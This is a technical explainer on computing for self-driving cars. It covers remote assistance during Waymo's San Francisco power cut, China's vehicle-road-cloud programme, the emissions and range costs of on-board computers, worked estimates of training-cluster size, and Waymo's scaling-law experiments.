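Some off-board work can be done over a slow network. Developers prepare detailed maps in the data centre, and each car carries a copy. Fleet dispatch has to be off-board because the software must compare the positions of all the cars and waiting passengers. Route planning across a city can use traffic reports from the whole fleet. If a new route arrives three seconds late, the passenger may lose a little time, but the car can continue safely in its lane.

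With remote assistance, a car that needs help determining how to proceed, for instance at a construction zone, sends camera views and its own interpretation of the scene to a human operator. According to Schafhalter and colleagues (2025), the operator then answers the car's question or draws a route for it to follow. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls Waymo's operators "fleet response" agents. The car still does its own steering and braking, so a network delay doesn't directly delay an emergency stop, but it can leave the car standing in the road.

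### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a human a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

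A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get help quickly. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes.

A company that plans for the average number of requests could still have too little capacity, because one event can make many cars send requests at the same time. The same event can also weaken the network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular service as well as traffic lights. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

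Stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, staff may need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

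Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The data centre now supplies this slowly changing information, and the car can make more of the urgent decisions itself.

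### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China is trying to do some of the sensing and computing outside the car. Its "vehicle-road-cloud integration" programme links cars with roadside sensors and cloud control systems in 20 pilot cities, according to the business news service Yicai. Caixin's *'Vehicle-Road-Cloud' Integration Paves the Way for Autonomous Driving* (2024) puts the planned investment at more than 30 billion yuan.

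According to China Daily, supporters of off-board computation argue that a car's sensors have a limited range and that its need for computing keeps growing. A camera on a pole can cover the road round a corner, and one roadside computer can serve every passing car. Simulations by Schafhalter and colleagues (2023) support the argument about visibility. When another vehicle ran a red light, neither on-board nor cloud detection prevented a crash, because the vehicle came into view too late. When the vehicles shared their positions through the cloud, the self-driving car braked in time. Position messages are also far smaller than images. But sharing works only if the other vehicle has a connection or a roadside sensor detects it.

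The programme's published results mostly concern how much China has built. By September 2025 the country had 17 national test zones and over 35,000 kilometres of test roads, and had issued more than 10,000 test licences, according to industry ministry figures in GMT8 Press' *Our country is accelerating the construction of 20 pilot cities* (2025). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January that ten functions were ready for wide use, including traffic-light information and cooperative emergency collision avoidance. These reports don't show whether crashes have fallen or whether any carmaker has been able to install a smaller computer.

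Carmakers have been reluctant to join. The test roads make up less than 1 per cent of the 5.4 million kilometres that China hopes to equip eventually, so a car for the national market needs a computer that can drive it without roadside equipment. Few cars can use the equipment. ResearchInChina's *Vehicle-road-cloud Integration and C-V2X Industry Research Report, 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500,000 new cars, or 2.2 per cent, were built with the necessary radio in 2024. It forecasts a share of more than 8 per cent in 2028.

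Carmakers also find it hard to charge customers for the connection, according to All About Industries' *China*, although the government remains committed to the plan. Yicai's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* reports that industry insiders estimate the eventual cost at 2.7 trillion yuan ($376 billion).

### Electricity for a billion cars

Keeping the computation in the car means that the car has to supply the electricity. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the resulting emissions for a worldwide fleet with a simple product:

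yearly emissions = number of cars × computer power × hours driven per day × 365 × emissions per kilowatt-hour

If one billion cars each drive for an hour a day, their computers would produce as much emissions as all data centres did in 2018 if each computer draws 840 watts. The threshold falls to about 560 watts if electricity use is compared instead of emissions. At 840 watts, the cars would use 307 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 205 that Sudhakar and colleagues give for the data centres.

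They also ran a simulation with a million random draws. They assumed 1.2 billion vehicles, up to 95 per cent of them self-driving, and an average of 0.79 hours of driving a day, give or take 40 per cent. To estimate the computers' power, they timed a vision network on a desktop GPU and scaled the result to Orin using the two chips' TOPS per watt. With an average of eight cameras, ten vision tasks and 60 frames per second, the expected emissions were about twice those of data centres in 2018.

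Their best-known figure, a limit of 1.2 kilowatts per car, is not a safe target, because a fleet of computers drawing that much would usually emit more than the data centres. In 90 per cent of the simulated cases where the cars' emissions equalled those of the data centres, the computers drew less than 1.2 kilowatts. At the simulation's average values, emissions are equal at about 0.9 kilowatts per car.

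Emissions rise in proportion to each factor in the formula, so 100 million taxis that drive ten hours a day produce the same computing emissions as a billion private cars that drive for one. The computer's power draw is the least certain factor because nobody knows what software driverless cars will run. A billion computers like Tesla's 72-watt HW3 would produce about 9 per cent of the data centres' 2018 emissions. With two Thor development kits per car, drawing 700 watts in total, the share would be 83 per cent.

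Forecasts for 2050 vary even more. If the computing work doubles every three years and nearly all cars drive themselves, efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions from the cars' computers at the 2018 level of data centres. Car chips had been doubling their TOPS per watt only every 2.8 years. The estimate leaves out sensors, hardware manufacture and model training. Data centres have grown since 2018, so the same fleet would be smaller relative to today's data centres.

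Moving the computation to a data centre might not save much electricity. In *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity*, Patanè, Achir and colleagues (2026) assume almost the same energy per operation in a car as in the cloud, plus 2.7 microjoules for each bit sent over the internet. At that rate, uploading 100 megabits per second uses 270 watts in the network, not far below the 350 watts of a Thor development kit. Uploading features at 25 megabits per second uses 68 watts. These figures are averages, and network equipment uses much of its power whether or not a particular car is sending data.

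### The effect on an electric car's range

The computer draws power for every hour the car is on, so it costs more range in slow traffic than on a fast road:

range = battery capacity × average speed ÷ (power for driving + power for the computer)

The table assumes a 75-kilowatt-hour battery and energy use of 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres in a city, at an average of 30 km/h, and 20 on a motorway, at 110 km/h. Driving therefore takes 4.5 kilowatts in the city and 22 kilowatts on the motorway.

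| Computer | City range | Loss | Motorway range | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 km | – | 375 km | – |
| 500 W | 450 km | 10% | 367 km | 2% |
| 1,500 W | 375 km | 25% | 351 km | 6% |

Cooling would add to the computer's power use, and a taxi loses range while it waits with its computer on. At 1,500 watts, the computer uses 15 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour shift, a fifth of the battery's capacity. Lin and colleagues calculated a smaller loss of range, up to 12 per cent from a 2.5-kilowatt load, which implies that driving itself took about 18 kilowatts, as it might on a fast road.

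### Parked cars as servers

The opposite proposal is to send data-centre work to idle car computers. Tom's Hardware reports that in October 2025 Elon Musk suggested using parked Teslas as "a giant distributed inference fleet". He imagined 100 million cars with a kilowatt of computing each, or 100 gigawatts in total, with power and cooling already in place. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025), the idea came up in a discussion of Tesla's AI5 chip, which might have more capacity than driving needs. Musk has since said that cars will stay on AI4.

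Today's fleet is far from that scale. The roughly four million cars with HW3 would draw about 0.3 gigawatts at full load. A car that ran a one-kilowatt computer for 23 hours a day would use 23 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive about 150 kilometres in the city, so it would have to be plugged in and its owner would expect payment. Memory also limits what the cars could run. AI4 has 32 gigabytes across its two chips, while a language model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes in INT8. Splitting such a model among several cars would require sending intermediate results over home internet connections for every word generated.

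Small, independent tasks are a better fit. Patanè and colleagues simulated cars in Rome's traffic that ran tasks for nearby phone users through 5G base stations. The cars handled most of the work within tens of milliseconds, and owners earned enough to pay for up to 157 kilometres of driving a month. Emissions were over 99 per cent lower than with a dedicated local server, but this comparison treats the cars' computers as already installed. The scheme must also screen out cars that report more spare capacity than they have, because they accept tasks and then miss the deadlines.

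## Planning calculations: how many machines a training team needs

To plan a development cluster, a developer has to work out how many machines it takes to process a given amount of driving data in an acceptable time. The fullest public calculation of this kind is in the planning article that NVIDIA published in October 2017. Its author, Adam Grzywaczewski, was a deep learning solution architect at the company, according to the technology news site The Next Platform. The hardware in his calculation is long out of date, but he published all his inputs, so anyone can check the result and repeat the steps for a newer model.

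### How 100 cars became 104 terabytes

Grzywaczewski assumed a fleet of 100 cars, about the size of the test fleets that Waymo, General Motors and Ford had announced. Waymo had driven three million miles by then, and its human drivers still had to intervene about once every 5,000 miles, so he took three million miles as the minimum a developer would need. Waymo's enlarged fleet would have needed 21 months to cover that distance. He rounded the 21 months down to one working year of 260 eight-hour days, or 2,080 hours per car.

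Five two-megapixel cameras produce over three terabytes of raw video an hour, which he rounded down to one:

100 cars × 2,080 hours × 1 terabyte per hour = 208,000 terabytes

He then kept one frame per second out of 30 and assumed 70-fold compression. Together these steps shrink the data by a factor of 2,100, leaving about 0.0005 of the original, or 104 terabytes. Grzywaczewski called these inputs conservative, meaning that he had chosen them to avoid exaggerating the need. He thought 70-fold compression would damage the images too much for real use.

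Developers do compress driving video about that much. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the company's Alpamayo driving models, lists an open dataset of 1,700 hours that takes up 133 terabytes. The video comes from seven cameras, each recording about two megapixels per frame at 30 frames per second. Uncompressed, the video alone would fill about 8,000 terabytes, 60 times as much. Another NVIDIA page gives 100 terabytes for nearly the same number of hours, which would make the ratio about 80.

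But video formats save much of that space by storing only the changes between frames, which works less well when frames are a second apart. The open dataset also keeps every frame, so an hour of driving takes 78 gigabytes, compared with half a gigabyte in the 2017 estimate.

### From 104 terabytes to 142 machines

Driving networks were trade secrets, so Grzywaczewski used three public image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a whole picture. He knew how many megabytes of pictures one GPU could process per second while training each of them. He also assumed that training would take 50 epochs. For Inception V3, the most demanding of the three, one GPU would need:

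50 epochs × 104 terabytes ÷ 19 megabytes per second ≈ 9.1 years

NVIDIA's DGX-1 machine contained eight GPUs. The newer version, with Volta chips, trained one of the classifiers 2.5 times as fast as the older version, and Grzywaczewski applied that speed-up to all three classifiers. One of the newer machines could therefore process 8 × 19 × 2.5 = 380 megabytes per second and finish a run in 166 days.

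He imagined a team of 30 people, of whom a fifth have a training job running at any time, and gave each of the six jobs seven days. The general formula is:

machines = jobs × epochs × dataset size ÷ (throughput of one machine × target time)

With his inputs, this becomes 6 × 50 × 104 terabytes ÷ (380 megabytes per second × 604,800 seconds). If a terabyte is a million megabytes, the answer is 136 machines. Grzywaczewski's figure of 142 follows from binary units, in which a terabyte is 1,048,576 megabytes.

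| Network | Throughput of one older GPU | One run on one older GPU | One run on a Volta DGX-1 | Machines for six runs in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 19 MB/s | 9.1 years | 166 days | 142 |
| ResNet-50 | 28 MB/s | 6.2 years | 113 days | 97 |
| AlexNet | 150 MB/s | 1.2 years | 21 days | 18 |

The choice of network alone changes the answer by a factor of eight.

### Slightly bolder inputs, eleven times the machines

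Grzywaczewski repeated the calculation with less cautious inputs and arrived at 1,556 machines for Inception V3. None of his changes more than doubles an input, but the changes compound because the formula multiplies the inputs.

| Input | Cautious | Bolder | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 125 | 1.25 |
| Hours per car | 2,080 | 3,250 | 1.56 |
| Raw data per hour | 1 TB | 1.5 TB | 1.5 |
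| Share left after sampling and compression | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 1.6 |
| Simultaneous jobs | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Target time | 7 days | 6 days | 1.17 |
| Machines | 142 | 1,556 | 10.9 |

The dataset grows from 104 to 487.5 terabytes, which accounts for a factor of 4.7. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from a larger team that does more work and wants results sooner.

NVIDIA's published table contains an error. For AlexNet with the bolder inputs, it lists a training time of 194 days on one machine and a need for 197 machines. If 197 machines finish 12 jobs in six days, each job takes 98.5 machine-days. Multiplying AlexNet's 21 days by 4.7 gives about the same figure, so the 197 machines are right and the 194 days are about twice the correct training time.

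### Does n times the data need n² times the computing?

Grzywaczewski also wrote that when a dataset grows by a factor of n, the computing grows by a factor of n², a claim that The Next Platform repeated. He reasoned that a network needs more parameters to learn from more data without forgetting what it learned earlier. The work in one epoch is roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters, so doubling both quadruples the work.

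The claim therefore holds only if the developer enlarges the model in proportion to the data. With the same model and number of epochs, twice the data needs twice the computing. Grzywaczewski's own formula also makes computing proportional to data. If he had squared the data factor of 4.7, his bolder estimate would have been about 7,300 machines instead of 1,556.

Computing doesn't have to grow in proportion to the data. In one test in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its first Alpamayo model, researchers increased the training set from 100,000 to two million video segments but kept the number of training steps fixed. The model saw each segment less often, so the total computing stayed the same, and its predictions still improved. Developers can use measured scaling laws to decide how much to enlarge the model when the data grow.

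### Iteration time and team size

Iteration time is how long a developer waits for one training run to finish. The Inception V3 run takes 166 machine-days however many machines share it, assuming they work together perfectly. With 142 machines, the team can run six jobs at a time for a week each, or 26 jobs at a time for 30 days each. Either way, it completes about 310 runs a year. But engineers can use results to plan the next runs 52 times a year with weekly runs, compared with 12 times with monthly runs. Finishing six runs a day would take nearly 1,000 machines.

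The formula also assumes a steady flow of jobs. If nine people submit a job in the same week instead of six, either each run takes 10.5 days or three people have to wait.

A later NVIDIA article, *Building AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA DGX A100 for Autonomous Vehicles*, divides development into three phases. Engineers first explore many ideas on 10,000 to 20,000 images and expect results within one to three hours. They then train the more promising networks overnight on 200,000 to 300,000 images. Only networks meant for release are trained on the full dataset, which may take five to ten days.

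NVIDIA's example team develops ten networks and runs ten experiments a day on each. One DGX-1 trains on 300,000 images in a day, enough for one experiment, so the team needs 100 of them. The newer DGX A100 does the same work about three times as fast, which reduces the number to 34. NVIDIA puts the peak speed of the chip in the DGX A100 at 10 to 20 times that of its predecessor, but measured a gain of only three to five times on driving networks.

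The total of 100 machines in this example is close to Grzywaczewski's 142 only by coincidence. Each of his six jobs goes through 3.7 billion images, about 12,000 times as many as each of the 100 experiments here.

### Mining and replay

Besides training, a cluster is used for data mining and replay. In data mining, trained networks search raw recordings for scenes worth labelling. Replay, the open-loop test on old recordings, lets engineers see whether new driving software has got worse at anything. NVIDIA calculated how many DGX A100 machines each kind of work would need in three scenarios. The totals below add together the scenarios of the same size.

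| Work | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 6 | 28 | 44 |
| Training | 34 | 125 | 334 |
| Replay | 24 | 48 | 95 |
| Total | 64 | 201 | 473 |

Based on these figures, a developer who counts only training machines buys between half and three-quarters of the machines the team needs. Simulation and map-making would require even more.

The large scenario needs only 44 machines for mining because NVIDIA allows 120 days for the work, compared with 30 in the small scenario. With 30 days, it would need 176. The replay figure for the large scenario seems to contain an error. NVIDIA lists 10.8 billion frames for 75,000 hours of recordings, but at the frame rate in its other scenarios, that many hours would contain 8.1 billion frames and need about 72 machines. The listed figures would fit 100,000 hours.

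### Why machines do not add up perfectly

Each of Grzywaczewski's six jobs runs on about 24 machines with 190 GPUs in total, and the formula assumes that these GPUs work 190 times as fast as one GPU. He warned that this speedup is hard to achieve.

The main obstacle is communication. Each GPU calculates corrections, called gradients, from its share of a batch, and the GPUs have to combine these before the next batch can start. Suppose one machine needs a second per batch and an exchange between machines takes 50 milliseconds. If ten machines share the batch, each computes for 100 milliseconds and the exchange brings the total to 150, so ten machines are only 6.7 times as fast as one.

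Software can run part of the exchange during the backward pass, which helps as long as the exchange takes less time than the pass. A faster connection also helps. Grzywaczewski wrote that most automotive networks gain little beyond two or three GPUs on an ordinary computer's internal connection. NVIDIA's link between GPUs moved 300 gigabytes per second. Developers can also give each machine more data per batch, so it computes for longer between exchanges. But larger batches mean fewer corrections per epoch, so the network may need more epochs to reach the same accuracy.

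Slow storage can also leave GPUs waiting for data. At 380 megabytes per second each, 142 machines together read 54 gigabytes per second. Grzywaczewski noted that a machine working on high-resolution images can take in more than three gigabytes per second, which would raise the total above 400. Machines can read a small dataset from their own drives after the first epoch, but 104 terabytes did not fit, so they had to keep reading from shared storage.

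The CPUs in each machine also have to decode the images and vary them, for instance by cropping them at random. Even with simple pictures, preparing images for eight GPUs could use all of a server CPU's capacity. Samsung's researchers moved some of this preparation to the GPUs, which left less GPU time for training.

Grzywaczewski's estimate does not allow for failures. If, for illustration, each machine failed once in 1,000 days on average, a job on 24 machines would have about a 15 per cent chance of being interrupted within a week. In the bolder scenario, where each job runs on 130 machines for six days, the chance would be over 50 per cent. Developers save copies of the partly trained network so they can resume from the last one, but restarting still takes time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a paper on a language model, includes startup and recovery in the recorded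 time for one training stage.

As with car chips, the share of peak speed achieved reflects most of these losses. *EngGPT2* (2026), another language-model paper, reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in about 250,000 GPU-hours. That is 63 trillion FLOP per second on each A100 GPU, or 20 per cent of its rated 312 trillion.

### How well the 2017 assumptions hold up

Grzywaczewski's guess at the amount of driving was good. The fleet in the estimate collects 208,000 hours, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 on 80,000 hours and its successor on about 115,000. However, NVIDIA reported in a later article that only 30 to 50 per cent of collected data is useful, because lenses get dirty, sensors fail and many recordings show much the same thing. If 40 per cent of the 104 terabytes is useful, the estimate falls from 142 machines to 57.

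The use of image classifiers is a weaker point in the calculation. Inception V3 normally takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, while a two-megapixel camera frame has 22 times as many pixels. Measuring the work in megabytes hides this difference. Stronger compression makes a frame smaller on disk, but the GPU still processes every pixel after decompression. If Grzywaczewski had assumed 140-fold compression, his formula would have given half as many machines, even though the GPUs would have had just as much arithmetic to do.

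One frame per second is probably too few for some models. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?*, trained several driving models on the same scenes at different frame rates, starting at two per second. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model with about three billion parameters, had an average path error of 1.50 metres at two frames per second and 0.86 at 12. A much smaller model did best at six frames per second and was about as inaccurate at 12 as at two. The team argues that extra frames contain less and less useful information, and that a small model has no capacity to spare for information that isn't useful.

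The same experiments show that an extra epoch and an equal amount of extra data can produce different results, although the sizing formula treats them as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues trained AutoVLA for 25 epochs at two frames per second and for five epochs at ten, which takes about the same computing. Its driving score was 77.9 in the first case and 81.1 in the second. For another large model, DriveVLA-W0, the difference was only 0.6 points.

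Fifty epochs are still common for smaller models and datasets. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) trained a driving model for 40 to 60 epochs and reduced the number on some of the larger datasets to save computing. Large models built on a pretrained language model need far fewer. Liu and colleagues used four epochs for DriveVLA-W0 and five for AutoVLA.

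Grzywaczewski's employer sold the machines he was counting, so assumptions that raise the total deserve particular attention. The most important is that all six jobs are always full runs through the dataset. But he also reduced the amount of data far below what the cameras produce, and his estimate can still be useful to buyers because he published a spreadsheet in which they could change every input and recalculate it.

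### The same estimate for a 2026 driving model

Counting FLOP avoids the problem with megabytes because it measures the work the GPU does. This estimate uses Alpamayo 1.5, the ten-billion-parameter model from the bench tests. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, the training data include more than a billion images from 80,000 hours of driving. Four cameras at one frame per second would produce 1.15 billion images in that time, so the total is consistent with Grzywaczewski's sampling rate. The model's input, however, is short bursts of four frames per camera, with longer gaps between bursts.

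In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the image encoder divides a picture into 640 patches and condenses them to 160 tokens for the language model. NVIDIA says the language model has 8.2 billion parameters. The encoder has 0.58 billion, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which breaks down the memory use of the first Alpamayo model.

| Input | Value | Source |
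|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 1 billion | NVIDIA |
| Patches and tokens per image | 640 and 160 | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Language model | 8.2 billion parameters | NVIDIA |
| Image encoder | 0.58 billion parameters | *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* |
| Epochs | 5 | Liu and colleagues, for AutoVLA |
| Peak speed of an H100 GPU | 989 trillion FLOP per second (16-bit) | NVIDIA's rating |
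| Share of peak achieved | 20 per cent | *EngGPT2* |
| Jobs and target time | 6 jobs in 7 days | Grzywaczewski |

For each image, the work is:

- language model: 6 × 8.2 billion × 160 tokens ≈ 7.9 trillion FLOP
- image encoder: 6 × 0.58 billion × 640 patches ≈ 2.2 trillion FLOP

That makes about 10 trillion FLOP per image, and 5 × 10²² FLOP for five epochs of a billion images. An H100 at 20 per cent of its peak does 198 trillion FLOP per second, so one run takes about 70,000 GPU-hours. Finishing it in seven days takes 417 GPUs, or 52 machines with eight GPUs each. Six simultaneous runs need 313 machines.

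The result is more than twice Grzywaczewski's 142 machines, although an H100 machine is rated about eight times as fast as a Volta DGX-1. Changing one input at a time shows how uncertain the result is.

| Change | Machines |
|---|---|
| None | 313 |
| One epoch | 63 |
| 50 epochs, as in 2017 | 3,130 |
| 40 per cent of peak speed | 156 |
| A100 GPUs | about 990 |
| Every frame from seven cameras | about 19,000 |
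| Alpamayo 2 Super, with a billion images | about 1,000 |

The last row is for the successor model, whose language model has 32 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). We assume the same encoder and the same number of tokens per image. If the number of images grew in proportion to the hours of driving, the total would be about 1,500.

The number of epochs is the least certain input because it comes from a different model. The share of peak speed, 20 per cent, also comes from elsewhere, and a well-tuned cluster may do better. Both could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the estimate is no more precise than "hundreds of machines".

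### Work that the new estimate leaves out

The estimate covers one round of training on recorded driving. It leaves out the output text, the predicted path and the comparisons between tokens, which would add roughly a tenth. It also leaves out the original training of the language model, which would add much more, but Alpamayo's developers did not have to repeat that training for each run.

Alpamayo also goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers for each update and learns from their scores. Another large model grades the reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* describes this as too computationally demanding for the full dataset and uses a smaller, selected one. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) describes a newer method that does the reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, so the cluster has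 to run the simulation as well as train the model.

Choosing the training data also takes computing. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which describes an openly published driving model, suggests that NVIDIA probably selected its 80,000 hours from more than a million. At the mining speed in NVIDIA's DGX A100 article, running ten networks on every frame from ten cameras for a million hours of driving would take about 30,000 machine-days. Processing only one frame per second would reduce this to 1,000 machine-days, still nearly as much as one Alpamayo training run on the same machines.

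A training team also needs computing time for the experiments that precede the final run. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports using 10,186 GPU-hours to establish the scaling law for a model that predicts driving video, of which 8,424 went into finding good training settings. Published totals often omit such work. For example, the ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* excludes discarded runs, retries and side experiments.

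### Smaller models and shorter jobs

Many driving models can be trained with a tiny fraction of the computing estimated for Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI trained a model with 68 million parameters on about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day on one machine with eight H100s. *PerceptDrive* (2026) reports about 410 GPU-hours for a system that also contains large networks trained earlier. *DriveAnchor* (2026) describes a planner that uses lists of objects and lanes instead of images. One of its three training stages took 16.9 hours on 32 GPUs.

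| Training job | GPU-hours | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| KE:SAI's driving model | under 192 | H100 |
| *PerceptDrive* | about 410 | MI308X |
| *DriveAnchor*, stage 2 of 3 | 541 | A100 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, estimated above | about 70,000 | H100 |

A team that ran six jobs a week with KE:SAI's model would need one machine instead of 313. The small model also scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. The larger models can explain their decisions in words, and NVIDIA intends them as teachers for smaller models and as tools for labelling data. Because the number of machines depends so much on the model, a developer has to choose a model before sizing a cluster.

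Teams can also adapt a large model without training it again from the start. *OpenLongTail* (2026) fine-tuned the first Alpamayo model, continuing its training on a small set of rare driving situations. The first stage took 1,149 steps of 32 examples each on one machine with eight H200s. With 16 images per example and the assumptions above, that would take about an hour. A team could run many such jobs on a few machines and rent a larger cluster for the occasional full training run.

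### What the arithmetic is good for

The formula is more reliable for comparing options than for predicting a total. A manager can be fairly sure that three full runs a week would need about half as many machines as six, even though the estimate of 313 machines for six is uncertain. The calculation also shows where savings would matter. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a way of condensing images from several cameras and moments into 8 tokens each instead of 160, with no loss of accuracy in its test. This cuts the number of tokens by 95 per cent, but would cut the computing by only about 70 per cent because the image encoder still has to process every patch.

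A team that already has a model can replace the most uncertain inputs with measurements. It can train for an hour on one machine to find the throughput, then repeat the test on two, four and eight machines to see how much speed it loses to communication. The team has some control over the remaining inputs, which are the amount of data, the number of epochs and how fast it wants to work.

Developers can also use the formula to estimate the cost of a training run. *EngGPT2* assumes a price of €2 per A100 GPU-hour. At that price, one Alpamayo run on A100s would cost about €445,000. A developer can weigh that against the salaries of engineers waiting for the result.

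The formula does not measure how well the finished model drives. Grzywaczewski sized his cluster for three million miles of data, an amount he considered too small for a finished product.

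## Controlled training experiments: model size, data and computing budget

A sizing formula assumes the model and dataset are already chosen. To choose them, a developer needs to know how much a model improves with more parameters, more driving data or more training. Researchers measure this in scaling experiments, where they train many versions of one model and vary only these quantities.

### How a scaling experiment works

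The usual method comes from a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla. Researchers fix a training budget in FLOP and use it to train models of different sizes. A model with twice the parameters can train on only half as many examples. A very small model trains on plenty of examples but lacks the capacity to learn from them, and a very large one trains on too few. A plot of final error against model size therefore forms a U, and its lowest point marks the compute-optimal size for that budget.

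The researchers repeat this at several budgets and fit a power law to the best sizes:

best model size = constant × budget^exponent

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the computing budget multiplies the best model size by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.5, making the budget 100 times as large makes the best model size ten times as large. The best number of training examples has its own exponent.

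### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, applied this method to driving at Waymo. Their models take in lists of road users, lane lines and traffic lights from the past five seconds rather than camera images. From these, they predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The models generate these movements as tokens, much as a language model generates text.

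The dataset covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of human driving. The team cut it into 59.8 million segments of 30 seconds and took about nine training examples from each, 541 million in total. Each example spans 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples are nearly the same and the total overstates the variety in the data.

The team trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. The best model size grew as the budget to the power of 0.63 (± 0.08), and the best number of examples as the budget to the power of 0.44 (± 0.06). A 10 per cent increase in data should therefore come with roughly 15 per cent more parameters.

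### What doubling the data costs

The exponents show what a developer with twice as much data should do:

- computing: 2^(1/0.44) ≈ 4.8 times as much
- model size: 4.8^0.63 ≈ 2.7 times as large

| Training computing | Best model size | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 4.8 times | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 18 times | 7.6 times |

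These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a model 2.7 times as large, trained on twice as many examples, should need 5.4 times the computing instead of 4.8. The discrepancy arises because the measured exponents add up to 1.07 instead of about 1, and it is well within the error. Across the error ranges, doubling the data requires a model 2.1 to 3.7 times as large and about four to seven times the computing. The central estimate of about five is somewhat above the fourfold increase that Grzywaczewski's n² claim implies.

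A developer who follows the rule therefore needs about five times as many machines to keep the same iteration time. Training the old model on the doubled dataset takes only twice as many machines but yields a smaller improvement. To run the larger model, the car also has to do 2.7 times as much arithmetic and read 2.7 times as many parameters in each cycle.

Waymo's budgets were small in absolute terms. By the team's formula, a forward pass takes about 849 FLOP per parameter, leaving out the comparisons between tokens, and training takes three times as much. One pass of the largest model through all the examples then costs:

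118 million × 849 × 3 × 541 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100 running at 20 per cent of its peak would need about 230 hours for this training. The same assumption gave an estimate of 70,000 GPU-hours for Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained on less than a fifth as much driving but had to process images. The 230 hours exclude the work of Waymo's perception networks, which had already turned the sensor data into lists.

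### Small models and a floor under the error

At the same training budget, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight, so a model must train on a great many of them to learn less common situations. Driving may also need less stored knowledge than language does.

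Even the largest of the 84 models is small for an on-board computer. In INT8 it takes up 0.12 gigabytes, and a Thor chip could read it once in less than half a millisecond. However, these models receive finished lists of objects, and a complete car also has to run the perception networks that produce those lists.

The best model size for a given training budget isn't necessarily the best for a car. A developer pays for training once but for inference in every vehicle, so it can make sense to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. Near the bottom of the U-shaped error curve, a somewhat smaller model has only slightly more error.

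The error fell as the computing budget grew, but the curve began to flatten. A power law plus a constant fitted the results significantly better than a power law alone, and the constant represents error that more computing would not remove. Some of this error may come from real uncertainty, such as whether the driver ahead will turn. The team suspects that the overlapping examples, the limited data and the simple description of the scene also contribute, all of which a developer could improve.

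Other road users could supply some of the missing data. The team trained models on the recorded movements of surrounding traffic, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

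### Do larger models drive better?

To test this in closed loop, the team briefly retrained the models to follow a route and ran each one in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The software chose one close to the average of the others, with a bonus for progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. The team adjusted the bonus so that all the models drove about equally assertively.

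The number of failed scenarios fell as the training budget grew, in much the same way as the prediction error. Earlier research, by contrast, had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. The team points out that those comparisons mixed different kinds of model, while this one changed only the scale.

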